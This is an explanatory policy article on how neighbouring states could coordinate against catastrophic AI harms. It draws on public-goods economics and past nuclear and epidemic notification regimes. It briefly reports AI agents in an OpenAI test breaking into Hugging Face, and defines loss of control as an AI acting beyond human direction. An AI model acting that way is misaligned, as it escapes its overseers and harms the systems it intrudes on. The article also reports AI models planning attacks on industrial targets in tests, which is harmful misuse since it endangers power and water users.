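# Regional coordination against catastrophic AI risk

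## What regional coordination on AI emergencies involves

Regional coordination on AI emergencies is joint planning, information sharing and response by neighbouring states to deal with AI harms that are too large for one of them to handle alone. It borrows from the arrangements states already have for floods, epidemics and nuclear accidents. The main difference is that a state may have no authority over the company whose model harms it, because a small number of companies, mostly in the United States and China, build the most capable models.

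A hypothetical attack on a shared power grid shows what states would need to coordinate. Three neighbouring states, A, B and C, are connected to the grid. One winter evening, attackers use an AI model to find and exploit weaknesses in the software that controls substations in A. The failure spreads through the connecting lines, and within an hour A and B have no power and C has lost half its supply. Engineers in A can see the attackers' commands in their logs, but engineers in B see only the supply from A collapsing, which looks like an equipment failure. C has a crew that knows how to restart a grid after a blackout, but nobody has asked for its help. The model's developer is on another continent, where it is the middle of the night, and each government is calling a different person there.

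Information sharing would have given B's engineers early access to A's logs. It requires each state to have a point of contact, meaning an office with the authority and staff to send and receive warnings.

Joint incident response is what the states do together once the emergency has begun. C's crew drives to A, the three grid operators agree on the order in which to reconnect their lines, and one government talks to the developer for all of them. Sending the crew is an example of mutual assistance, in which one state provides people, equipment or expertise at another's request.

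In a joint contingency plan, several states agree long before an emergency on who will do what under which conditions. Some of those conditions are escalation triggers, which oblige officials to pass an incident to a higher or wider authority. For instance, the three states might have agreed to refer any intrusion that cuts power in two of them to all three energy ministers. They could then have rehearsed the plan in a tabletop exercise, in which officials talk through their decisions in an invented crisis. The strategies depend on each other, because an office that receives a warning needs to know how to respond to it.

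Such an attack is no longer far-fetched. Sabin (2026), in *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems*, reports tests in which the security company Frenos gave ten AI models information about industrial targets and asked them to work out the steps of an attack. Three of the ten succeeded in about 90% of attempts. A plan is not enough to cause a blackout, and a real attacker would first have to gather the information that Frenos supplied. But the set-up was fairly simple, and a co-founder of Frenos thinks better tools could have raised the scores.

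The confusion in B is realistic too. In November 2026 a daylong Microsoft outage, a halt to flights across the United States and failures at banks followed one another within little more than a week. *What a doomsday cyberattack could look like* (Skinner, 2026) reports that officials found no evidence that the events were connected or malicious, but that the public still feared a major attack. Working out what is happening is harder for three governments that each hold part of the evidence than for a single government.

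### What counts as catastrophic

Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that AI causes or enables harm that would overwhelm a state's ordinary capacity to respond. Some writers instead use an absolute threshold for harm. In *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2025) expect an AI catastrophe to involve at least dozens of casualties or billions of dollars in damage. They find this threshold consistent with California's AI safety law SB 53 and the top tier of China's disaster relief plan.

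A fixed threshold of harm suits a law that has to tell companies what to report. It works less well between neighbouring states, because a loss that a large state can cover from its ordinary budget could overwhelm a small one. Measuring harm against a state's capacity to cope also fits how disaster agencies already think. The UN General Assembly's *Report of the open-ended intergovernmental expert working group on indicators and terminology* (2016) notes that a disaster may exceed a society's capacity to cope using its own resources, and lists "neighbouring jurisdictions" among those that may have to help.

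Most concern is about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, though an older model can also do a lot of damage if a hospital or power grid depends on it. An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes or contributes to harm. Laws and databases define the term differently, which makes it harder for states to compare information.

### What a state without a frontier developer can affect

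Most states are in the position of A, B and C. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Race Worth Winning* uses the term "middle powers" for states that have strong institutions and industry but cannot develop frontier AI, and so do not control whether or how anyone builds it. How much this matters is in dispute. Leicht's *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* argues that attempts to steer foreign developers through domestic law are faltering, with the European Union's AI Act as the main example. The Chatham House comment *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) is more hopeful about bargaining. It argues that states negotiating as a bloc have some leverage because AI companies want the trust of their government customers and want to avoid system-wide disruption.

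Leicht and Chatham House can both be right, because Leicht is writing about changing how companies develop AI, while Chatham House is writing mostly about access to models and help in a crisis. Countries have surer options within their own region, and these vary with the kind of emergency.

One example is the misuse of AI for cyberattacks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, lists measures that any state can demand of its utilities: regular checks for weaknesses, networks divided so that operators can isolate an infected part, and offline backups from which to rebuild. But A cannot close the attackers' account with the developer. If the model is open-weight, meaning anyone can download it and run it on their own computers, the developer cannot do so either, and nobody can recall the copies. In the Frenos tests that Sabin describes,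 the strongest open-weight model from outside the United States succeeded in 36% of attempts.

To guard against the use of AI in a biological attack, a state can require companies that make DNA to order to screen for dangerous sequences, watch for outbreaks, stockpile vaccines and impose quarantine. But it has no say over what a would-be attacker can learn from a foreign model or over DNA screening in neighboring countries, and an infection can still spread across its border.

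Loss of control is a situation in which an AI system acts outside human direction and people cannot readily stop or correct it. Definitions differ on when it begins, which matters to emergency planners. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* limits the term to cases in which regaining control is extremely costly or impossible, when a response team can do little. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) apply it earlier, once human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous general-purpose system. Their study for the research organisation RAND, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, found no clear threshold at which such an event should trigger an emergency response.

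The international report judged that the AI systems of 2025 could not yet cause a loss of control. Its evidence predates July 2026, when AI agents in an OpenAI test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models.

A state can order a data centre on its own soil to cut off a runaway AI system, but it can only ask a data centre abroad to do so. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about computing power, which is easier for a state to cut off when the computers are on its territory. In a pilot, the team rated the capabilities a government would need in a range of invented crises. Existing institutions could handle part of the cyber and biological cases, but loss of control looked much harder. Some of those scenarios required 12 of the 13 capabilities at once, so a single gap could make the whole response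 fail. The evidence is thin because the team covered only 13 of 65 capabilities, rated each at most twice, and did the rating itself. If the result holds up, it is a fair argument for pooling capabilities across a region, because few small states will have all twelve.

Infrastructure that depends on AI can also fail without an attack. A faulty update to a model that schedules power plants or clears payments could stop services in several states on the same morning. Chatham House lists financial markets frozen by cascading AI failures as one possible crisis, and suggests extending the crisis arrangements of the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities, to such shocks. A state has more influence over the outcome here than in the other cases because, although it cannot repair the model, it can require operators to keep a manual way of working and staff who still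 know how to use it.

Estimates of how well any of this would work are largely guesswork. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes efforts at resilience to AI as "largely untested", and its examples come from emergencies that did not involve AI.

### The phases of an emergency and the agencies that act in them

Emergency managers divide their work into phases. The table follows the UN General Assembly's definitions and applies them to the blackout. *Key concepts*, a glossary from the disaster system of the Southern African Development Community (SADC), uses the same wording for prevention and preparedness, so neighbouring countries there at least start from a shared vocabulary.

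| Phase | Meaning | In the grid case | Bodies likely to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevention | Avoiding existing and new risks | Utilities close known weaknesses; a regulator checks AI tools before grid operators adopt them | AI regulator or safety institute, CERT, intelligence services |
| Preparedness | Building the knowledge and capacity to anticipate, respond and recover | Plans, spare transformers, hospital generators, exercises | Civil protection agency, CERT, health authority, armed forces |
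| Response | Saving lives and meeting basic needs just before, during and right after the event | Operators isolate substations; crews bring fuel to hospitals; a government contacts the developer | CERT, civil protection agency, health authority, defence and intelligence services |
| Recovery | Restoring or improving services, livelihoods and assets | Engineers rebuild control systems from clean backups; investigators establish what happened | Civil protection agency, CERT, AI regulator |

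An AI regulator enforces rules on companies. An AI safety institute tests models and usually has no enforcement power. A CERT, or computer emergency response team, handles cyber incidents for a state or an organisation. Civil protection, which many states call disaster management, means the public agencies and plans that protect people in disasters. Health authorities watch for outbreaks and look after hospitals. Defence and intelligence services can often work out who is behind an attack, and they command transport and engineers. However, they guard their sources and may be the slowest to share what they know.

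China's Emergency Response Law divides the phases of emergency management a little differently, combining prevention with preparedness and making monitoring and early warning a separate phase. A separate monitoring phase makes some sense for AI, because the first signs of trouble may appear only in a company's logs. According to Zhang and colleagues, China's national emergency plan of February 2025 also lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases.

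Most of the effort so far has gone into prevention. In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) finds much work on testing models and restricting their use, but few proposals for coordinating a response when prevention fails.

States have to agree on who leads. In the blackout, the CERT and the civil protection agency could both claim the lead. *The Crowd in the Machine* (2026) argues for treating the largest cyberattacks on states as a class of disaster, with a designated coordinating authority and shared evidence. That seems right for a blackout, where keeping water and hospitals running soon becomes more urgent than dealing with malicious code. Mengesha and colleagues advise governments to name a lead institution in advance for each class of crisis, which takes very few resources.

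*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) gives criteria for checking how prepared a state is for AI emergencies. They include an emergency plan that covers AI, explicit arrangements between agencies, exercises with AI scenarios since 2024, and reviews after incidents. If a state has none of these, a regional arrangement has little to connect to there.

### Which states, and with what powers

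Some regional bodies, most clearly the European Union, have legal powers to oblige their members to act. Others, such as the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), work by consent. They convene governments, give advice and send help when a member asks. ASEAN has a disaster management committee and a relief coordination office, the AHA Centre. If A preferred to keep quiet about its logs, a body that works by consent could only ask for a report. A body with legal powers could require one, but an embarrassed ministry might still be slow to provide it.

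States can also join like-minded partners who are not neighbours. Chatham House describes a loose network for sharing information about AI risks, whose members include the EU, the UK, Kenya and Japan. It proposes strengthening the network so that it can share threat information and support cross-border rapid response teams in a crisis. Chatham House concedes that the network was not designed for political action, but its members have knowledge that A, B and C lack. For example, the UK's AI Security Institute has tested how Anthropic's Mythos model performs in simulated cyberattacks. Location matters much less for sharing knowledge about a model than for dealing with anything that spreads by wire, road or infection, and distant experts cannot reconnect a power line, so a state may well want both kinds of partner.

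Regional bodies already talk a good deal about AI and disasters, but mostly about using AI to manage disasters. IANS's *India, ASEAN commit to ethical use of AI in disaster management* (2026) reports that on 17 November 2026 India and ASEAN agreed to promote the responsible use of AI in disaster risk assessment, early warning and response coordination. Managing an emergency that AI has caused is a separate task, and a state can have excellent AI flood forecasts but not know whom to contact about a runaway model. The two subjects overlap because an agency that comes to rely on AI for its warnings has one more system that can fail.

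### The kinds of evidence

No regional body has yet had to manage an AI catastrophe, so the case for coordination rests on indirect evidence. Economists can model when neighbours gain by acting together, but their assumptions about costs and trust may not hold for actual governments. The record of regional bodies in nuclear accidents, epidemics and natural disasters shows how real governments act under pressure. Mengesha gives reasons for caution in applying that record to AI, where harms often fit no clear category, the time to respond may be shorter, and states lack decades of shared practice.

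Design studies and expert surveys record what informed people think would work. Rules in force are firmer evidence, but they show what governments have promised and reveal little about how those governments would act in an emergency. Tests and exercises come closer to showing actual behaviour, although participants usually know the crisis is invented. The AI incidents of 2026 were real, but some were near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but did not, and none grew into an emergency that neighbouring countries had to manage together.

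## When neighbouring states gain by acting together, in theory

Economists call something a public good if one person's use of it leaves no less for others and nobody can be kept from using it. Clean air is the usual example, and some protections against AI harm come close. If state A finds a weakness in the software that runs a shared power grid and gets the supplier to fix it, states B and C are safer too, whether or not they helped pay.

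B and C therefore have a reason not to pay, a problem economists call free-riding. *Regional Public Goods* (Arce and Sandler, 2002) illustrates it with Lake Victoria. If Kenya cleaned up the lake and then asked Tanzania and Uganda for a contribution, it could expect to collect very little. A state in Kenya's position will tend to clean only as much as the benefit to its own people justifies, so the lake stays dirtier than all three countries would like.

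Within a country, the government can overcome free-riding by taxing everyone. In a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006), the economist Scott Barrett points out that no authority can tax states this way, so an agreement between them lasts only if each member prefers keeping it to breaking it. In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025) expect free-riding on AI safety too. Whoever invests in safety bears the whole cost but shares the benefit with everyone, so companies and states are likely to invest too little.

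### How efforts combine

The strength of the temptation depends on how the states' efforts combine. Economists had traditionally assumed that contributions simply add up. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) described two other rules.

With a weakest-link good, everyone gets only as much protection as the smallest contributor provides. A dyke around a shared plain keeps out water only up to the height of its lowest point. Closing a vulnerability in a shared computer system works the same way if an attacker who gets in anywhere can reach everything.

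With a best-shot good, only the largest contribution counts. A specialist team that can rebuild a hacked control system is roughly a best-shot good, because one excellent team is worth more to a region than five mediocre ones.

Summation goods follow the traditional rule, under which the total supply is the sum of what each state contributes. Pooled monitoring is an example, since each state's logs and sensors add to the information available to all of them.

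Hirshleifer showed that the shortfall tends to be milder for weakest-link goods and worse for best-shot goods. A state that neglects its stretch of dyke floods itself as well as its neighbours, so it cannot free-ride, whereas every state can hope that another will pay for the expert team. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, with participants contributing in sequence, and the results strongly supported the theory.

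Real protections are harder to classify. Arce and Sandler treat monitoring disease outbreaks as weakest-link, because the least reliable information determines how prepared the region is. That is true of an infection that starts in the state with the poorest laboratories, but if the same attack strikes several states at once, only one of them needs to notice. Arce and Sandler called crisis squads best-shot in 2002, but in his own later chapter for the task force, Sandler listed them as threshold goods, which are of no use until contributions reach a certain level. The later label probably suits an AI response team better, since half a team may be unable to restart a grid at all.

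### Five states share warnings and install patches

Suppose that attackers use an AI model against five neighbouring states on the same day. Each state has a 0.3 chance of detecting the attack on the first day, independently of the others. If the states share warnings, they all miss it only if every one of them fails to notice, which has a probability of 0.7^5, or 0.17. The chance that at least one detects it is therefore

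1 − 0.7^5 = 0.83.

Sharing raises each state's chance of a first-day warning from 0.3 to 0.83 without anyone buying better equipment, but it increases false alarms in the same way. If each of the five states wrongly raises the alarm on 2% of quiet days, a state that acts on any of their alarms will respond to a false one on almost 10% of those days. Somebody therefore has to check a shared warning before it triggers an expensive response.

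Patching is less encouraging. Suppose that the five states run the same control software, and that each installs an urgent repair in time with probability 0.9. The chance that all five do so is

0.9^5 = 0.59.

Five fairly reliable states thus leave a gap somewhere about four times in ten. For the probability that all five succeed to reach 0.9, each would need to reach about 0.98. Help does the most good when it goes to the weakest state. If one of the five manages only 0.5, the joint probability drops to 0.33, and even flawless work by the other four could not raise it above 0.5.

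Both results assume that the states succeed or fail independently, which is doubtful for AI. If all five rely on the same notice from one developer, either they all receive it or none does, and the chance of detection stays at 0.3 even if they share. If half the attacks leave traces that each state can find for itself, and the other half show up only in the developer's records, sharing raises the chance of detection to about 0.57.

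Depending on the same developer helps states with patching. If the developer can push a repair to all five states at once, with a 90% chance of success, they are all repaired 90% of the time. If each state installs its own repair, with the same independent chance of success, they are all repaired only 59% of the time. The drawback of the shared update is that if it fails, no state is repaired.

Neighbouring states gain most from pooling warnings when they monitor AI risks in different ways, because states that rely on the same source have nothing new to tell each other. For example, one state might read power station logs, another might test AI models, and a third might have a good relationship with a foreign intelligence service.

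### Free-riding

The detection example also shows how free-riding starts. Each additional state that monitors raises the chance of detection by less than the one before, and the fifth raises it only from 0.76 to 0.83. Suppose an attack is certain to come this year, a first-day warning would save each state $100 million, and monitoring costs each state $10 million. The fifth state's monitoring is then worth about $7 million to that state and $36 million to all five together. If the fifth state considers only its own budget, it will not pay, although its monitoring would leave the region $26 million better off. The fourth state's own benefit just exceeds its cost. Four states would therefore pay, but each would prefer to be the one that doesn't.

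A regional fund may help less than it appears to. Arce and Sandler explain that when only the sum of contributions matters, states that already contribute may cut their own spending by the amount the fund collects from them, leaving the total unchanged. Money from outside the group of contributors avoids this problem.

The main difficulty with patching is that states may not trust their neighbours to keep up. A state's effort is worth more if its neighbours also make theirs, so it has good reason to keep up if it expects them to, and much less if it expects them to fall behind. Barbieri and Malueg, in *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods with Private Information*, modelled a weakest-link good whose contributors know their own costs but not each other's. They found several equilibria, meaning outcomes from which nobody would depart alone, and even the best was inefficient. Governments are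 in a slightly better position than these contributors, because a state that patches its systems usually gains some protection whatever its neighbours do.

Willingness is not enough if a state cannot afford its share. Barrett estimates that eradicating smallpox, a weakest-link task, cost the world about $100 million more than continuing to control the disease would have, and has saved about $1.35 billion a year. Yet some poor countries lacked the means to do their part, voluntary contributions were small, and the campaign nearly failed.

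Suppose a response team costs $50 million a year and is worth $20 million a year to each of five states. Together they would gain a net $50 million a year, but none of them would build it alone. Barrett thinks states in this position will probably provide the good if they coordinate their contributions. Hirshleifer's result is less encouraging. Much depends on whether one state in the region is rich enough to want the team for itself. If so, the others can wait for it to pay, but a region of small states may have no such state.

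Arce and Sandler suggest running such squads as clubs, which charge their members and turn away everyone else. That could work well for a shared laboratory that tests AI models. The idea is less convincing for a shared grid, because A knows that C might prolong its own blackout by refusing to send A its restart crew over unpaid dues.

Free-riding is one possible reason for the shortage of proposals for joint response that Mengesha found, although plain inattention would explain it as well.

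### Moral hazard in mutual assistance

Moral hazard is the tendency to take less care when somebody else will bear part of the loss. Arce and Sandler consider it a particular danger with weakest-link goods. A rich state has a reason to improve a poor neighbour's protection when its own safety depends on that protection, but its help gives the neighbour a reason to do less for itself. For example, an energy ministry that counts on C's crew may put off buying spare transformers.

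One remedy is to help only states that have made some minimum preparation, such as keeping backups they have tested. Another is to charge for call-outs. Both share the club's weakness, because a threat to withhold help is hard to believe when the damage would spread to the states making the threat.

Arce and Sandler argue that a donor with greater expertise may do better to help directly than to send money. When Ebola broke out in Zaire in 1995, a few donors sent medical staff and the rest sent cash. An AI emergency would probably call for staff, because engineers are scarce and cannot be hired quickly.

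Moral hazard is a limited concern, because a government would be reckless to economise on its own defences when help from its neighbours is uncertain. The state where the power fails suffers first, and it cannot be sure that anyone will help, as Italy found in early 2020 when its European partners did not answer its request for assistance.

### The region, the state or the world

Arce and Sandler start from the principle that the people affected by a public good should be the ones who decide about it. A group that is too small ignores benefits to outsiders and provides too little, while in one that is too large, some members pay for something that doesn't benefit them. *National Governance of Public Health Responses in a Pandemic?* describes a related rule, subsidiarity, which leaves powers at the lowest possible level unless a higher one would be more effective.

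By that standard, much of AI preparedness is a national matter. Offline backups and hospital generators mainly protect the state that pays for them, so that state has enough reason to buy them without a treaty.

The case for regional coordination is strongest where countries' infrastructure is physically connected. Arce and Sandler describe a Central American power grid that six countries each joined by contributing their own infrastructure. A failure in the grid affects the region whatever the cause, and repair crews from neighbouring countries are more likely to speak the local language. Neighbours also tend to have existing channels that they can use for new purposes. ASEAN's members, for example, used contacts from a trade agreement to coordinate their position on East Timor.

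Smaller groups also find it easier to agree. *Locating regional health policy* attributes this partly to the similar laws and cultures of neighbouring countries. Barrett adds that agreements between fewer countries are easier to enforce. In his example, the United States and Canada would each like to keep polluting the Great Lakes while the other cleans them up. They can sign a treaty under which each cuts its pollution only as long as the other does. The threat to stop is believable because neither wants to clean up alone. As the number of countries grows, those that suspend their own efforts to punish a single defector harm themselves more, so they tend not to do it. Other countries went ahead with the Kyoto Protocol on climate change after the United States declined to join. Five states with a joint monitoring centre are much closer to the Great Lakes case than to Kyoto.

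Critics of the regional approach object that AI harm spreads through networks that have little to do with geography, since a faulty model fails wherever people use it. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reports that researchers favour international agreements over domestic rules partly for this reason and partly because the supply chain for AI hardware is global.

The developers are also outside the region, and Chatham House does not think any existing international body, regional or global, is well suited to managing an AI crisis. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), the value of exchanging information depends on whether the exchange covers the actors relevant to the hazard. A regional network that includes no developer may therefore give its five members little information they don't already have. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) argues that access to frontier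 AI is becoming part of national cyber defence and that others can revoke it. If all five states defend themselves with the same foreign model, that model is a single point of failure, and they could all lose access to it on the same day.

Supporters of regional action can accept nearly all of this and still have a case, because harm often has to be repaired somewhere other than where it began. If a model in California causes a blackout in another country, local engineers still have to restore the power. Blomquist and colleagues add that safety rules for nuclear power, aviation and food often began at national or regional level and spread from there. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, for instance, the United States improved its own nuclear safety first and influenced international standards later. This gives some support to a region that wants to start small, but the process is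 slow, and Blomquist and colleagues themselves expect that advanced AI may bring fast-moving risks that cross borders.

Rivalry between neighbours is an objection that is harder to answer. Arce and Sandler point out that Brazil, Argentina and Chile kept competing even while they cooperated in the trade bloc Mercosur. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) responds to such worries by arguing that competitors can still share certain safety information, as Boeing and Airbus do. The comparison is limited because neither company is likely to sabotage the other's aircraft, whereas a hostile neighbour could use the logs of a hacked substation to work out where to strike.

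Secrecy is a weakest-link good, as Arce and Sandler note, since one leak is enough to end it. If each of five members independently keeps a secret with probability 0.9, it stays secret with probability 0.59. A sensible compromise would be to tell every member what to look for and what to patch, but share details of the victim's systems only with those who need them. This would lose some of the benefit of sharing, but probably not most of it.

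Neighbours may also all need help at once. Suppose each of five states has a 0.1 chance of needing the response team in a given month. If their troubles are independent, the chance that two or more need it in the same month is only about 0.08, so one team will usually be enough. If the trouble comes from a single model that all five use, there is a 0.1 chance that they all need the team at the same time, and four will have to wait. Partners can help in that case if they use a different supplier, but being on another continent is not enough.

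Finally, a regional centre might duplicate global bodies. Mathias Cormann, the head of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, described a common framework for reporting AI incidents that could grow into an international response centre, according to Digital Watch's *Policymaker’s Guide to International AI Safety Coordination*, a summary of a panel discussion. If each state had to report to both the regional and the international centre, officials would have to fill in two sets of forms during a crisis. Sandler notes that a larger body can often work more cheaply because it spreads its fixed costs over several regions.

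A larger body may also be the only one with the money to act. The Economic Community of West African States was the natural organisation to fight river blindness in its region, but it could not afford to, so the World Health Organization started the control programme.

Duplication is more wasteful for some goods than for others. A second response team in the same place may add little, but a second way of detecting attacks is well worth having if it draws on different sources, for the same reason that sharing warnings helped the five states.

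### What such models cannot establish

The probabilities and prices in these examples are arbitrary. Other numbers would change the size of the gains and could easily change whether a particular state finds it worth taking part. Assuming independence is especially generous in the patching example, because attackers look for the state that has not installed the repair.

The models also treat each state as a single decision-maker that knows what it stands to gain and lose. In the blackout, A's energy ministry might want to share its logs while its intelligence service wanted to withhold them, and calculating A's national interest would not show which of them would win.

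Theory also cannot settle which game the states are playing. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) portrays AI governance as a case in which individually rational choices leave everyone worse off, but it offers only informal arguments for two of its five conditions. It is also about restraint in developing very advanced AI, where the incentives may be quite different from those of neighbours in a blackout. The type of game matters because an agreement needs penalties if states are tempted to free-ride, whereas publishing their patching records might be enough if they merely doubt each other.

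Hirshleifer thinks people behave so unselfishly in disasters because their community's survival may depend on each person doing their duty, which makes the situation resemble a weakest-link good. But he was writing about members of a community, and governments that answer to their own voters may be slower to help strangers across a border.

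## How regional arrangements performed in nuclear accidents, epidemics and disasters

Governments have decades of experience in warning and helping their neighbours during nuclear accidents, epidemics and storms. The record is mixed, and it shows how officials behave when a warning would embarrass their own government, a factor the economic models leave out.

### Chernobyl and the duty to notify

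At around 10 a.m. on 28 April 1986, Sweden's radiation authority heard that monitors at the Forsmark nuclear plant had sounded the alarm as employees were leaving. Staff found nothing abnormal inside the reactor buildings. The Swedish National Institute of Radiation Protection's *Chernobyl* (1986) reports that the news reached the defence research institute, which ran a network of air samplers to detect nuclear weapons tests, at 12.15. Its scientists analysed a sample just taken in Stockholm and could tell from the mix of radioactive substances that there had been a reactor accident. Wind data ruled out every Swedish reactor and pointed to the western Soviet Union, where Chernobyl was one of five candidate sites. The radiation authority had these findings by about 1 p.m.

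The reactor had exploded two days earlier. According to Swedes in the States, Moscow officials at first denied an accident when Swedish diplomats asked, and changed their answer only after Sweden threatened to file an alert with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The Soviet Union confirmed the accident late that night, the Kyiv Post reports.

Part of the delay was Sweden's fault. Radiation had begun to rise at some Swedish monitoring stations on 27 April, but the authority did not start collecting their readings systematically until after the alarm at Forsmark. A state can have the right sensors and still lose a day because nobody checks their readings, and the same could easily happen with power grid logs. Once the Swedes checked, they could protect themselves without Soviet help. Farmers kept their cows indoors where the grass was too contaminated, and radioactive iodine in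 dairy milk stayed well below the limit.

Five months after the Chernobyl explosion, states adopted the *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*, the kind of binding agreement that Cold War tensions had previously blocked, as Chatham House notes. It now has 136 parties, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency. Under the text published by the Centre for International Law, the duty to notify begins when an accident at a reactor or another listed facility releases, or is likely to release, radioactive material that may cross a border and affect safety in another state. The state responsible must notify the states at risk "forthwith", directly or through the IAEA, and give the nature, time and place of the accident. It must promptly follow up with what it knows about the cause, the release, the weather and its own protective measures. The IAEA passes the notice on. Each party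 names a point of contact who is available at all hours, and the IAEA keeps the list up to date.

Much of this would suit AI. The duty to notify covers private companies under a state's jurisdiction, and a state does not have to know the cause of an accident before it sends the first notice. A less familiar clause may be just as useful. It lets a party that has no nuclear activities, but borders a nuclear state that has not joined, ask the IAEA to study how it could set up its own radiation monitoring. Most states are in a similar position with AI developers, and a regional body could likewise help its members monitor their own grids and networks.

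The Convention's weak point is that the state where the accident happened decides whether it matters to other states. The Convention sets no deadline in hours and no penalty for failing to notify other states, and a party can opt out of both arbitration and the International Court of Justice.

This weakness showed in autumn 2017, when stations across Europe detected small amounts of radioactive ruthenium. The French nuclear regulator, ASN, reasoned in *Ruthenium 106 in the ambient air in France* that it could only have come from an uncontrolled release, and noted that no country had told the IAEA it was the source, although the Convention requires the responsible country to do so. The group of European nuclear regulators, ENSREG, said in *2017: Release of Ruthenium-106* that simulations placed the source between the Volga and the Urals. A Russian institute set up an international commission,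 which met twice without agreeing on the source, and the European regulators' request to take measurements on site got no positive answer. Nuclear Engineering International reports that a later study, using data from 176 measuring stations in 29 countries, named the Mayak reprocessing plant as the most likely source. Neither Mayak nor any other Russian nuclear facility had reported an incident.

Letting the state where a release originates judge its significance weakens the duty to notify. The levels measured in Europe were harmless, so that state could argue that the duty never applied. By 2017 Europeans could trace a release much better than Sweden could in 1986, but they still could not make the responsible state admit to it.

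### ECURIE, the European radiological alert

The European Community added its own system, the European Community Urgent Radiological Information Exchange (ECURIE), with a different trigger. The Council of the European Communities' *Council Decision of 14 December 1987 on Community arrangements* (1987) requires a member state to send a notice when it decides to take widespread measures to protect its own public from radiation. This duty is harder to evade than one that depends on a judgement about harm abroad, because a government that has told its citizens to stay indoors cannot plausibly claim that nothing is wrong. An AI version could require a state to alert its neighbours whenever it orders a utility or a hospital group to disconnect an AI system.

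The state sends its notice to the European Commission and to the members likely to be affected, with its reasons for acting. The Commission immediately forwards the information to all the other members, which report back on the steps they have taken and the radioactivity they measure in food, water and the environment. The decision also requires contact points that work around the clock and regular tests of the procedure. States may withhold information for reasons of national security, an exception that governments would probably use more often for AI.

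The drawback of the trigger is that no warning goes out until a government acts. When a Belgian facility released radioactive iodine, the authorities rated the incident and analysed environmental samples before restricting the consumption of local vegetables and milk. Agriculture XPRT's *Belgian nuclear authorities alert EC about measures taken* reports that the Commission forwarded the alert at once, but by then the release was over.

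Automatic measurement makes up for some of this. *The European Radiological Data Exchange Platform EURDEP* (De Cort, 2018) describes a companion system that collects readings from about 5,100 stations in 39 European countries, up from 12 countries when it began in 1996. Any participant that submits its own data gets full access to everyone else's, which gives states a reason to join. The platform also sends a notification when a country's radiation readings have been missing for 48 hours. A similar alert would be worth having for AI, since an operator's monitoring feed may stop because an attacker has reached it.

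On 4 June 2008, a coolant leak at the Krško nuclear plant in Slovenia put ECURIE to an embarrassing test. The crew noticed the leak at 15:07 and declared an "unusual event" at 15:56, according to the operator's timeline, NEK's *Information on unusual event* (2008). The European Commission (2008) recorded Slovenia's alert at 17:38, and all 27 member states then received it. But DW's *Nuclear Alert* (2008) reports that Slovenia had sent its immediate neighbours a form marked as an exercise, so Austria, Italy and Hungary thought it was a drill while more distant countries were getting the real alert.

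Croatia did worse, although it co-owns the plant and its capital is 30 kilometres away. The head of its emergencies bureau told Digges (2008) he had heard about the leak from "friends from Austria". The IAEA said it had notified Croatia immediately, and a Croatian radio station accused the national electricity company of concealing the incident for more than three hours. If both are right, Croatia had received the news through two channels, but neither had reached the head of the emergencies bureau.

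Dalton (2008), in *Provisional Level 0 INES Rating For Incident At Slovenia's Krsko*, reported the day after the leak that it had no safety significance. Slovenia took no measures to protect the public, so it probably had no duty to send an alert. World Nuclear News' *'Mistakes' in incident reporting trigger media frenzy* gives the opposite account of the mistake, saying that a wrong form made a minor incident look serious. The German environment minister said he preferred unnecessary alerts to too few, while his Austrian counterpart said the episode had damaged his confidence in Slovenia's warnings. Regular drills also carry a risk, because officials who receive many practice messages may take a real one for practice, particularly if only a word on a form distinguishes the two.

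### The International Health Regulations

The main rules for epidemics are global. The International Health Regulations, whose 2005 revision came into force in 2007, require each state to have a national focal point, an office that can communicate with the World Health Organization (WHO) at any hour. According to *Descriptive review and evaluation of the functioning of the International Health Regulations* (Anema, Druyts and colleagues, 2012), a state must notify WHO within 24 hours if its officials judge that an event meets at least two of four criteria: it has a serious effect on public health, it is unusual or unexpected, it carries a significant risk of international spread, or it carries a significant risk of restrictions on travel or trade. States must always notify WHO of smallpox, polio, SARS and new types of human influenza.

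The four questions in the International Health Regulations are an attractive model for AI because they do not depend on a list of known dangers. *Validity of International Health Regulations in Reporting Emerging Infectious Diseases* (Edelstein, Heymann and colleagues, 2012) tested how well the questions identify events of international concern. An investigator applied them to 175 past disease events, using only what people knew at the time. Three experts then judged, with hindsight, that 46 of the events had been of international concern. The questions flagged 44 of those 46, but also 80 of the other 129, so only about one notice in three would have concerned an event that turned out to matter.

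Those false alarms are tolerable while notices are few, because missing a pandemic does far more harm than checking a false alarm. But the investigator's answers matched the experts' verdict 96% of the time on travel and trade restrictions, 81% on international spread, 58% on unusualness and only 50% on seriousness. An AI trigger built on words like "serious" would probably have the same problem, and one based on whether an incident has reached a second country or forced a service offline should do better. Edelstein and colleagues acknowledge that the test left out politics, and their investigator did not have to answer to a minister.

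Anema and colleagues surveyed the national focal points, the offices that notify WHO of health emergencies, of 133 countries in 2009 and 2010. Almost nine in ten thought the 24-hour limit for notification was reasonable, but 40% needed clearance from two or three people or offices before they could notify WHO, and this caused delays. 31% worried that contacting neighbouring countries early would needlessly alarm their governments, and 22% worried that it would lead to unnecessary restrictions on trade or travel, while 45% had none of the listed concerns. A state that reports an AI failure in its banks or ports would have similar worries about investors and customers.

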